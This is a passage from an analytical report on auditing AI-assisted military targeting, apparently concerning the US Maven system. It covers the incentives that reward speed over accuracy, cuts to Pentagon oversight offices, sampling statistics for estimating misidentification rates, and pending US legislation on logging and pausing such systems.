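| Fast cell | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |

The fast cell finds about nine times as many real targets and makes 30 times as many mistakes, but it looks ten times as good when judged by volume.

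There is an innocent reason to measure speed, because anyone with a clock can time an exercise, whereas finding out whether a target was correct may take months and a visit to the site. Faster work can also be more accurate. CSET argues that the manual process it replaced was prone to errors, from gathering the data to approving the strike. Soldiers in the exercises also noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse, and worked with the developers to improve it, which they could do because they could see the practice targets. In a war, the people who use the software seldom find out whether the man they nominated as a target was a fighter.

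### Companies and programme offices

At least 21 software and AI companies helped to develop Maven, and CSET's interviewees put the number as high as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, used feedback from soldiers and the programme office to decide which companies to bring in and which to drop. The threat of being dropped gives a company a reason to fix errors, but only those its customers can see. If customers cannot see a product's errors, they are likely to choose it for its speed and convenience.

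The programme office also has a stake in how well a system appears to perform. In April 2026 the Pentagon was pushing to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a formal programme with a settled place in the budget, on an "aggressive" timeline (CSET's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026)). Officials asking other parts of the department to adopt a system have little reason to volunteer evidence that it performs poorly.

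None of this is evidence that anyone falsified a Maven score, and nobody would need to. Choosing which true result to publish can be enough. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time when it flags something, and a company runs ten tests, each with 50 flagged images:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

typical best of ten ≈ 70 + 1.54 × 6.5 ≈ 80 percent

If the company publishes only its best test result, readers see 80 percent. Officials and vendors have a fair reason to keep detailed scores secret, because an enemy could use them, but the secrecy means readers cannot tell whether the published figure came from the best of ten tests or the only one.

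### The office that tests weapons

Congress tried to solve this problem for weapons in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. It created a Pentagon test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee realistic trials and report to the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

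Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. The number of positions has since recovered slightly, and those listed for January 2026 in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, add up to 45. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them.

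The remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls" had grown. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. A smaller office doesn't prove that Maven was tested less, but the staff were already worried that the services could use a fast-track route for new systems to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts were on the office's list, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Sen. Warren's office (2026).

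Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated the savings at $300 million a year. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. But Congress gave the office 60 days from the passage of the 2026 spending law to report on the effects of the cuts, and by May 2026 it had not (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The department may well have had duplicated jobs to cut, but without that report, nobody outside can tell which ones they were.

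### Secrecy and careers

By 31 July 2026 the test office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The usual argument for secrecy is that an enemy would exploit a system's known weaknesses, such as a model that performs poorly on tanks in snow. That is a strong reason to withhold new results but a weak one to take down reports that have been public for years, since any foreign intelligence service that wanted them will have copies.

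Secrecy distorts the record mainly because officials can choose what to release. They can announce how many targets they struck but keep the files on those targets classified, so critics have nothing to check the claim against. Insiders can face the same barrier. When the Pentagon's own Civilian Protection Center of Excellence tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen, it was "boxed out", a defense official told The Intercept. Officials also prevented it from investigating the Minab strike.

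People who know about errors may fear for their jobs. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of civilian harm assessments, lost his post after blowing the whistle on plans to dismantle its work, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The administration also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Hegseth has removed other senior officers without publicly explaining why, and says he does so out of respect for them (ProPublica (2026)). Officers who don't know why a colleague was fired can't be sure what is safe to report.

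This evidence concerns people who objected to policy, and it doesn't show that any officer hid a mistaken strike to protect a career. Fear of prosecution is even harder to demonstrate. The hundreds of released assessments from Iraq and Syria record no disciplinary action, so officers who reported an honest mistake in those years had little to fear from the law. Several commanders also told Hegseth in writing that he was wrong about civilian protection, so fear has not kept everyone quiet.

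### The inspector general's evaluation

The most detailed official evidence on how these incentives work inside the department comes from a DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluation, dated 13 May, of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The department adopted the plan in 2022 after the Kabul strike and the New York Times' reporting on Iraq and Syria. The plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, and the department was supposed to finish them all by 30 September 2025, the end of the fiscal year.

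It fully met none of the 11 objectives. In February 2025 the evaluators rated most of them "mostly complete" and the rest "partially complete" (seven and four in the main text, six and five in the appendix). By July they had changed all 11 ratings to "at risk" because one or more of the responsible offices had stopped work.

An objective was rated complete only if every office assigned to it had finished every action. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the first objective had been finished in December 2024, which would make the score one out of 11. But the "mostly complete" rating was generous, because it included work that was merely on schedule. The evaluation measured whether offices had carried out a plan and didn't test whether strikes had become more accurate.

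Three of the objectives matter most for measuring targeting errors:

| Objective | Progress | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce misidentification and cognitive bias | The Army reopened a school that trains "red teams" to challenge a proposed target | The school lost its contract funding, and no standard says how confident intelligence must be before a strike |
| Standardise reporting and data on civilian harm | The Army reached three of five milestones on a central data platform | The Army stopped paying for the platform |
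| Standardise assessments | Most commands set up assessment cells | The cells had too little training and no minimum list of questions to answer |

The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it to standardise only the words for levels of certainty, not the level required for a strike. That may be a fair reading of the plan, but it leaves each command to decide how much certainty a strike requires.

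The data platform was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025, and the Center of Excellence needed it for three of its nine statutory purposes. Users who tested the platform had found it unusable, which was a reason to stop the project. But the department didn't replace the platform, and the commands still lack a shared record of their mistakes.

The plan's progress reports had the same weakness as strike assessments. Offices reported their own progress through an online tool, and a policy official admitted that its data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said both that it had checked what the commands reported and that nobody had used the tool. The evaluators couldn't settle the matter because policy officials refused to give them access to the tool or let them watch a meeting of the plan's steering committee.

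Most of the work stopped without an order. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing the Center of Excellence or cutting it sharply, and the Army also wanted to scrap the plan and Instruction 3000.17. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the steering committee had not met since December 2024. An official at one command told the evaluators that the command didn't want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. That is a reasonable choice for a manager with a limited budget, and it let the programme decline without anyone being formally responsible for ending it.

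The inspector general recommended a plan, with staff and tools specified, to make sure the department complied with the two laws on civilian casualties. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, "partially" agreed but saw no need for such a plan. He argued that the department already complied with the first law because it had named a senior official responsible for civilian casualty policy, and with the second because the centre still had full-time staff. The evaluators answered that the first law also requires that official to "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" a detailed policy, and that the second gives the centre specific duties. The evaluators seem to be right, since on Colby's reading a centre with one employee and no work would comply with the second law. The recommendation remained unresolved when they published their report.

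Other critics consider the evaluation too lenient. Bryant called it a "whitewash" that ignored a deliberate shutdown, and Just Security notes doubts about the political independence of the new inspector general, whose predecessor the administration had fired. But the evaluation's main findings embarrass the department, which makes them fairly credible. The department's reluctance to measure results predates Hegseth. In March 2024, under President Biden, GAO recommended that the department set performance goals and measures to find out whether the plan was having any effect, and the department disagreed.

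### Nine people and an AI assistant

The Center of Excellence was on course to be fully operational by the end of 2025. Instead it shrank that year from 40 people to nine, seven civilians and two service members. Across the department, the number of people working on civilian harm fell from a little under 200 to around two dozen by the time of the Iran war, some of them part time (Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026)). The department estimated in 2024 that the plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal 2026, although the department had asked for cuts, and the request for 2027 appears to include no money for it, according to Just Security.

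The centre's unpublished annual report, which The Intercept obtained, describes an AI assistant that staff developed in the meantime. They added the centre's data on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already uses, so that officers could ask it about the civilian environment during an operation. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent. Several other units have asked for it.

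The assistant seems to be for judging who and what is near a target, not for investigating deaths afterwards. This is useful because two dozen people facing thousands of strikes may have to choose between a fast assessment and none. A defense official said a related tool, built with the help of Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

The only performance figure again measures speed. An AI assistant that overlooked a school would finish just as quickly, and its assessment would look as complete as a good one. Officers could compare its output with experienced analysts' assessments of the same places, but most of those analysts have left.

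### Reasons to be accurate

The military also has strong reasons to hit the right target, and its own officers have made that case. In early 2025 Hegseth gave the heads of the major commands three options for the civilian-harm programme, none of which kept it intact: cut its staff by 65 percent, keep only a small office in Washington, or end it. According to Defense One, nine chose the mildest cut and two rejected all three options.

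Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its programme staff. It told Hegseth's office that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. It said it needed at least nine people to function, but it ended up with one.

Joint Staff and command officials gave the inspector general further reasons. A bomb on the wrong house is a wasted bomb, the real target is still there, and staff have to deal with the consequences when they could be planning the next operation. Mistakes also damage alliances and supply the enemy with propaganda. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded in Afghanistan, used to talk about "insurgent math", in which every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. Nobody has measured that number properly, but taking it literally gives a striking result. If each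 strike kills one person and a share *p* of them are fighters, the enemy shrinks only if:

*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 10/11 ≈ 91 percent

At Lavender's reported 90 percent, such a campaign would slightly enlarge the enemy it was fighting.

Professional pride also matters. One retired general told ProPublica that protecting civilians and fighting effectively were "two sides of the same coin". General Alexus Grynkewich, now head of European Command, co-wrote a paper that called the programme a "watershed" development.

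These statements are good evidence of what commanders believe but weaker evidence that the programme worked, because the commands were defending their own staff and the published extracts contain no figures. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials said the policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the previous year. Others who had worked on the programme later told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths in Yemen and Iran. The second view is safer, because the wrong database entry at Minab had gone uncorrected for years before the cuts.

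Commanders also have a weaker incentive to be accurate than to be fast, because mistakes are harder to see. A commander sees a faster targeting cycle the same day, but sees the harm from a mistake only if somebody discovers it. If the file lists a dead farmer as an enemy killed in action, the strike appears to have succeeded. The people who would have corrected such files were among the first to lose their jobs.

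Pressure from allies has weakened too. In September 2026, a multinational group on protecting civilians, which the United States co-founded, met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation (Allam and Rose 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Whether the programme was redundant

The Army's acting secretary wrote in February 2025 that the programme was redundant and that Congress should repeal the law behind it. The Joint Staff disagreed. The case for redundancy has some merit, because American forces already had lawyers, rules of engagement and collateral damage estimates. A 2021 inspector general's report found that Central Command followed its doctrine and procedures when it selected and struck targets, and the RAND researchers thought the department did an excellent job of documenting its compliance with the law of war.

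Both reviews, however, found serious faults in how the military recorded and investigated civilian harm, which the new staff were there to fix. Law-of-war procedures assess whether a commander acted reasonably on the information available. They don't require anyone to check afterwards how often that information was wrong. Hegseth objected less to duplication than to the focus on civilians, which officials told ProPublica he considered "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality".

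The department now seems to be reconsidering. In April 2026, Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, four months after he had told the inspector general that no compliance plan was necessary. This matches the mildest option in Hegseth's poll the year before, and the commanders endorsed it again. His plan would let regional commands rebuild their teams and would move the Center of Excellence to the Joint Staff from the Army, which had asked to close it. When ProPublica reported the proposal in August, Hegseth had not publicly approved it.

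Colby's memo said that 70 people could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Their work would probably improve the official count, but the memo said less about challenging proposed targets before a strike. The new teams would also still work for the commanders whose strikes they assess.

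## How an audit of AI-assisted targeting could work

An audit of AI-assisted targeting has to start before the strike, with a record of what the analyst's screen showed, because nobody can reliably reconstruct this afterwards. Without that record, a command may have "no way of knowing" whether AI helped to select a target, as happened at Central Command. An auditor who has the record can draw a random sample of cases, ask outside analysts to judge them again, find out who was present at each strike and publish an error rate. No armed force has publicly done all of this.

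### A record of every nomination

The software should save a record of each nomination automatically, whether or not a strike follows. The most useful fields are ones that investigators of past strikes lacked:

| What the system saves | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each data source, and the date of its newest evidence | Whether the target relied on an old entry, as at Minab |
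| Model, version, score and threshold | Which model made the nomination, and whether officers had lowered the threshold to get more targets |
| A copy of the reviewer's screen | Whether the reviewer could see the age of the data and other analysts' doubts |
| Time spent and changes made | Whether reviewers ever disagreed with the software |
| Approver, expected civilian harm and standard of certainty | What the commander believed at the time |
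| Rejections, with the reason | Which of the software's mistakes people caught |

The date in the first row should change only when somebody adds new evidence. If it changed whenever an analyst reapproved an entry, the school at Minab would have looked recently confirmed. A review time of three seconds is good evidence that nobody checked the file, but a review time of ten minutes may only mean that the reviewer stepped away with the file open.

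To stop anyone from altering the record later, the system could send a time-stamped copy to an office outside the command at the moment of approval. Storage isn't an obstacle, since 5,000 nominations a day at 10 megabytes per record would take up 50 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Staff could still discuss a target by phone and leave no record, so the auditor should also compare the records with the log of weapons fired and report every strike that has no record.

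The department evidently has some of this information already. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a sworn declaration in June 2026 for a lawsuit against xAI. The officer stated that a government version of the company's Grok model had contributed to Maven workflows used to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The declaration links the model to a group of strikes, but not to any particular strike.

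### Drawing the sample

The auditor, not the command, should choose which strikes to check, at random from the full log. The auditor should do this within days of each strike, so that staff can save all the video and investigators can start before witnesses move away.

How many strikes the auditor needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an error rate of about 10 percent to within 3 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence:

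verified strikes needed = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

The required sample hardly depends on the size of the campaign. It is about 373 for 13,000 targets and 383 for 130,000. For a campaign as small as the boat strikes, with 81 vessels, the auditor could check all of them.

Showing that errors are very rare takes a different calculation. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 strikes would be:

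0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Three hundred verified strikes without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If there is one error, the same claim requires about 470 verified strikes. A commander who wanted to claim fewer than one error in 1,000 would need about 3,000 verified strikes with no errors.

A low overall error rate could also hide a high rate for vehicles or people, because the targets in a campaign against a state may be mostly bunkers, radars and factories, which are fairly easy to identify. If commanders want a separate rate for each type of target, each type needs its own sample of roughly the same size.

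The auditor should still investigate complaints, but count them separately from the random sample. Suppose outsiders complain about 200 of 13,000 strikes, and the auditor checks all 200 and finds 120 misidentifications. The auditor also checks a random 400 of the other 12,800 strikes and finds 8 misidentifications, or 2 percent of the sample.

estimated errors = 120 + 2% × 12,800 = 376, or 2.9% of all strikes

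A review that looked only at complaints would have reported 120 errors, or 0.9 percent.

Strikes alone can't give the software's precision, because of selective labels, so the auditor also needs a sample of nominations that nobody struck. Take the earlier example, in which software nominated 1,000 people, and 360 of the 400 whom the force struck were fighters. The software's precision could then have been anywhere from 36 to 96 percent. If the auditor examines a random 200 of the 600 rejected nominations and finds that 60 were fighters, the estimate becomes:

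(360 + 30% × 600) ÷ 1,000 = 54%

The margin of error is about 3 points. This assumes that the auditor can establish whether people who are still alive are fighters or civilians, which may take months of surveillance and is a serious intrusion on those who turn out to be civilians. The auditor should also note why each nomination failed, since a commander may have accepted that a man was a fighter but rejected the strike because there were children in the house.

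Finding the targets that the software missed is harder still. In the earlier district of 100,000 people, the 94,150 people the software did not flag include 100 fighters, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged people would contain about one. Measuring recall in tests with known targets makes more sense than putting thousands of ordinary people under surveillance.

### Blind re-judgement

Checking what happened at the site can take months, but outside analysts can re-examine the evidence within weeks. They should work for a different command and see only the evidence available at the time of approval. They should not see the software's labels, the decision or the outcome. Two analysts would judge each file separately, stating what they think the target is and how sure they are. If each analyst spent two hours on a file, 600 files would take 2,400 hours, or about four weeks for 15 people.

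Agreement between analysts can look better than it is. Suppose each calls 90 percent of the files military, and they agree on 84 percent. Two people who guessed at random, but used "military" just as often, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

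A score that low would suggest that the evidence in the files doesn't settle what the targets were, however confident the original analysts felt.

The auditor can also mix in files with known answers, such as one on a former barracks that is now a clinic, to measure how often the outside analysts make mistakes. Showing the software's label to a random half of the analysts would measure how much it influences people on real material, a more realistic test than the one the West Point cadets took.

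Blind re-judgement can test whether the evidence supported a decision, but it can't establish whether the decision was right. It would probably have caught the error in the Razzo case, where analysts took video of an ordinary family home as evidence of a headquarters. It would be much less likely to catch a convincing but false intelligence report, because the outside analysts would read the same report.

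### Finding out who was there

To establish ground truth, the auditor needs evidence from outside the original targeting file: full strike video, before-and-after satellite images, interviews, hospital and burial records, and armed groups' membership lists. The investigators who collect it shouldn't know whether AI nominated the target.

The auditor should set the definitions before anyone reviews a case, and record the target's status separately from harm to people nearby. The American and Red Cross standards for membership of an armed group differ, so the simplest solution is to classify each person under both and publish the error rate for each standard. This takes little extra work once investigators know what the person did.

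A case should count as settled only if at least two independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Otherwise it should stay "unknown" in both the published results and any data that developers later use for training. Auditors will be tempted to clear the backlog by moving the unknowns into whichever category the command or its critics think more likely.

### When a third of outcomes stay unknown

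Suppose the auditor draws 600 strikes and settles 400 of them, of which 40 hit the wrong target. The other 200 stay unknown. An official might report 40 ÷ 400 = 10 percent, with the 3-point margin from the formula, but this assumes that the unknown cases resemble the settled ones. The safer course is to calculate the two extremes:

lower bound = 40 ÷ 600 ≈ 6.7% (no unknown strike was a mistake)

upper bound = (40 + 200) ÷ 600 = 40% (every unknown strike was a mistake)

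Sampling error widens the range to roughly 5 to 44 percent. A larger sample would hardly help, because the gap between the bounds always equals the share of unknown cases, which is a third here. With 60,000 strikes and the same proportions, the range would still be 6.7 to 40 percent.

Neither extreme is likely, but there is no neutral way to choose a point between them. Mistaken strikes may be harder to settle, because a family that has fled can't give evidence and a command has less reason to look for it, but successful strikes may also be hard to settle, because armed groups often remove their dead.

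A better use of money is to work much harder on a few of the unknown cases. Suppose the auditor picks 50 of the 200 at random, pays for local investigators and long interviews, and settles 40. Of these, 12 were mistakes. Among the 50, between 12 and 22 were therefore mistakes, or 24 to 44 percent. Applied to all 200:

lower bound = 6.7% + ⅓ × 24% ≈ 14.7%

upper bound = 6.7% + ⅓ × 44% ≈ 21.3%

Sampling error widens this to roughly 10 to 26 percent, which is still imprecise but much more useful than 5 to 44 percent. It also shows that the simple figure of 10 percent was probably too low.

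The published result should include the counts behind the rate, in this case 40 wrong, 360 right and 200 unknown, along with the definitions and the range. If a command publishes only a percentage, readers can't tell how it treated the unknown cases.

### Who could carry it out

Four kinds of institution could plausibly do the work, but each lacks something an auditor needs.

| | Access to military records | Access to witnesses | Independence |
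|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Broad by law, incomplete in practice | Usually poor | Outside the command, but the president can dismiss the office-holder |
| Congress and its auditors | Can demand records and withhold money | Usually poor | Depends on who holds the majority |
| Court | Can order disclosure in a case before it | Through the parties | High |
| International body | Only what the attacker hands over | Often the best | High, but the attacker can reject the findings |

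The Pentagon's inspector general is the most practical choice of auditor, because the office has staff with security clearances and already evaluates commands. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that touches sensitive operational plans, but has to give Congress the reasons. The office can also be refused access in practice, as when officials would not let it use a tracking tool during its evaluation of the civilian-harm plan.

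In a more direct trial, announced on 11 May 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General is evaluating Southern Command's "joint targeting cycle", the process by which a command develops, approves and assesses targets. The office appears to have published no findings by early December. The strikes have continued, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that one on 30 November killed six people.

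Evaluators could find that officers followed every step of the process and still not know who was on the boats, especially if they accept the command's definition of an affiliate. They would learn more by checking what the command knew about each person before the strike and comparing its nominations with the results of Coast Guard boardings.

Congress can require and fund an audit, and its auditors at GAO have the statistical skills. But lawmakers can lose interest or change their minds after an election, and the committees mostly receive summaries the department writes.

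Courts are poorly suited to measuring an error rate because they hear only the cases that somebody manages to bring. An audit based on complaints has the same problem. American judges have also generally declined to rule on drone strikes. Crootof adds that the law leaves a gap for accidents, because criminal liability requires wilful conduct and a state owes nothing under the law of state responsibility unless it has committed a wrongful act. She wants a separate mechanism to compensate civilians harmed by accident. That would also help an auditor by giving families a reason to come forward with evidence, though some would have a reason to exaggerate. Courts have helped outside auditors most by forcing the release of files, as in the New York Times' lawsuits over Iraq and Syria.

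An international body can't draw a random sample of strikes without the strike log, and a government can dismiss its findings. The State Department dismissed the war crime finding of the United Nations mission that examined Minab.

The work should probably be divided. The inspector general would hold the sealed records and draw the sample, outside investigators would gather evidence at the sites without seeing the classified files, and GAO would check the method and the arithmetic. The investigators would need the locations, so the inspector general could mix in places that nobody struck to hide which ones came from the sample.

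### What American rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior review of certain autonomous weapons. The quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Because the directive covers weapons and Maven mostly recommends targets to people who then decide, most of what an auditor would want to examine falls outside it.

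That may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. ML Strategies, a consultancy, reports that the department must then review it every year. The order doesn't clearly favour tighter or looser rules, since the same memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption but also lists assurance and accountability among its four aims.

Congress has been working on its own version in the annual defence authorisation bill. The House text would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. According to Just Security, section 1524 of the House text calls for auditability and traceability but leaves the Pentagon to write the details. Section 1502 would create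 a programme for reporting AI incidents. An earlier draft of the programme covered any event in which an AI system "causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm", according to a law firm's summary, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*.

The Senate committee's text is more specific. Its section 1647 would require the department to keep records of target selection data and logic, test systems in realistic conditions, and maintain a repository of failures and near misses. Liang traces most of it to a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. That bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, also makes it policy to "maximize uses" of AI. The Pentagon's test office would do most of the testing, although the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

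By mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Neither version had become law by early December 2026. Compromise bills usually pass in December or January, and negotiators can drop or weaken any section before then. The previous year's act already requires the department to develop standards for its use of AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, though many of its AI provisions are mainly meant to speed up adoption.

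Several Senate bills go further on record-keeping. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* fits Maven best because it covers "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations". It would require logs good enough for investigations and after-action reviews, but doesn't specify what they must contain. The bill had no cosponsors when it appeared, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments.

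Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has the most useful provision on rejected nominations. Its incident repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would include cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Aviation reporting works partly because pilots can admit a near miss without much fear of punishment, and the bill would likewise let operators report concerns without reprisal. But without a count of all AI target selections, the repository could show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often they happen.

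Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require records of target selection, "decision logic" and operators' actions, as well as regular reports on incidents with civilian casualties. But the record-keeping section wouldn't apply to a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets, which weakens the bill considerably. The department could argue that a vision model inside Maven does exactly that, even though Maven as a whole also ranks targets and suggests weapons. If such a model makes a mistake early on, later reviewers tend to accept it.

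According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires a civilian harm assessment specific to AI or deals with investigations after a strike to which AI contributed. The legislation would therefore most likely produce better records without requiring anyone to check them against what happened. That would still be a large improvement, since an inspector general could check them later, but only if the records survive and include the rejected nominations.

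### Pausing a system after grave harm

No American rule automatically suspends an AI system after a disaster like Minab. In Foreign Policy In Focus, the journalist Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary halt to the system's use in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. He compares it to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features once failures pass an agreed level. Hudson says the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

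The proposed laws contain only parts of this. Gillibrand's bill would give the accountable officer the "authority and practical ability" to pause a system when law, policy or operational circumstances require it. The department would also have to say when operators must shut a system down, but those provisions don't require it to include civilian deaths. Schiff's bill would make the department "immediately cease all use" of any system that it can't certify as meeting the bill's requirements, but a civilian death wouldn't itself trigger this. The same paragraph then asks for a justification for "continued use", so the drafters seem not to have settled whether the system must stop. Trump's memorandum would stop companies from disabling systems that the military uses, according to ML Strategies, which leaves the decision to pause with the government.

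Hudson's rule has the advantage of taking effect before the final report, which the Pentagon has withheld for months in the Minab case. But Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so halting "comparable missions" could stop a campaign or push staff back to slower methods with their own errors. And if a command triggers the halt by accepting a death, it has a new reason not to accept it.

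Both problems have partial solutions. A credible outside report could trigger the halt, with the inspector general deciding which reports are credible. The halt could also be limited to strikes that share the suspected cause. After Minab, that would have meant suspending strikes on every site whose record was older than some limit until an analyst had checked the record against a recent image.

An audit could supply a second trigger for a pause, one that doesn't depend on a single terrible case. Suppose a force decides that a misidentification rate above 10 percent is unacceptable, and the auditor verifies 384 strikes. If the true rate were exactly 10 percent, about 38 misidentifications would be expected, and chance alone would produce 49 or more less than 5 percent of the time. The rule could therefore require a pause at 49 misidentifications. Somebody would have to defend tolerating a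 10 percent rate in public, which is probably one reason no force has adopted such a rule. The rule would also have to say in advance how to count unknown cases, because otherwise a command could avoid a pause by leaving its worst cases unsettled.

### Objections

Officials are most likely to object that an audit would reveal secrets, but an inspector general can read the files without publishing them. An enemy would learn less from an overall error rate than from the counts of targets by type that the White House has already released, and delaying publication by six months would protect current operations. The objection does hold for detailed results, which would show an enemy the software's weak points. The public would also have to trust the auditor, who may have been appointed by the president whose strikes are under review.

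An audit could work even in a large war, although David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China. The audit doesn't slow the approval of a strike, since software writes the record and the checking happens afterwards, and the sample stays about the same size however many targets the force hits. At 40 hours per case, 600 cases would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 people for a year. Before the recent cuts, the department had nearly 200 people working on civilian harm.

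Accuracy may also make a force more effective. Crootof cites research on Afghanistan which found that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more missions succeeded. This is only a correlation, and better intelligence may explain both improvements.

The objection that audits are too slow is reasonable when the aim is to learn from the results. The main bombing campaign in Iran lasted 38 days, and Maven's language models have changed within a year, so a full audit might describe software that is no longer in use. Blind re-judgement could give a warning within weeks, but only about errors that reviewers can see in the file.

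Auditors often can't reach the site. This matters less when a strike hits a school or a house in a country with working hospitals and phones. Airwars named 157 of the dead at Minab without official access. In an al-Shabaab village or on the open sea, most cases could stay unknown. If 80 percent did, the upper and lower bounds on the error rate would be 80 percentage points apart, and the audit could neither clear nor condemn the force. Statistical methods can't fix that. An auditor could recommend that commanders who can't find out whom they killed require stronger evidence before they strike, but can't make that policy choice for them.

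Armed groups can manipulate audits as well as targeting models. They can coach witnesses, invent victims or bury fighters as civilians. Selecting strikes at random helps, because a group doesn't know which of several hundred an auditor will examine. Evidence from satellite images or foreign hospitals is also harder to fake. But in a town the group fully controls, it can give every witness the same story, and two sources that seem independent may both come from its press office. The military that carried out the strikes can also tamper with evidence, such as by turning a camera away after a bad strike, so the record should include how much video exists.

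The software is fairly easy to deceive. Crootof recalls a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to detect them. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. An audit of strikes wouldn't reveal these failures, since nobody strikes a target that the software missed. Finding them requires tests with known targets and people trying to fool the system.

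The hardest objection is that an error rate means little without a comparison. If AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong target 10 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for analysts working alone, the software is saving lives. According to Just Security, Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* would require a similar comparison, letting the defense secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators.

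For a fair comparison, the auditor could sample strikes that people nominated without AI, but reliably distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent would take about 680 verified strikes of each kind. If Hudson is right that Maven supported nearly all the strikes in Iran, there may be too few strikes nominated without AI, and those may be unusual cases. Older figures such as Khan and Gopal's aren't a substitute, because they come from a different war and different kinds of target.

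A fairer test would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the software on the same raw data, and compare their target nominations before anyone acts on them. This works for fixed sites with known answers. It works less well for people, because the auditor would still need to know who they were, and no force will withhold a tool it trusts during a battle.

A good result in that test wouldn't settle whether to use the system at full speed. A force that halves its error rate but strikes ten times as many targets hits five times as many wrong ones, so a comparison has to include the number of strikes as well as the error rate.
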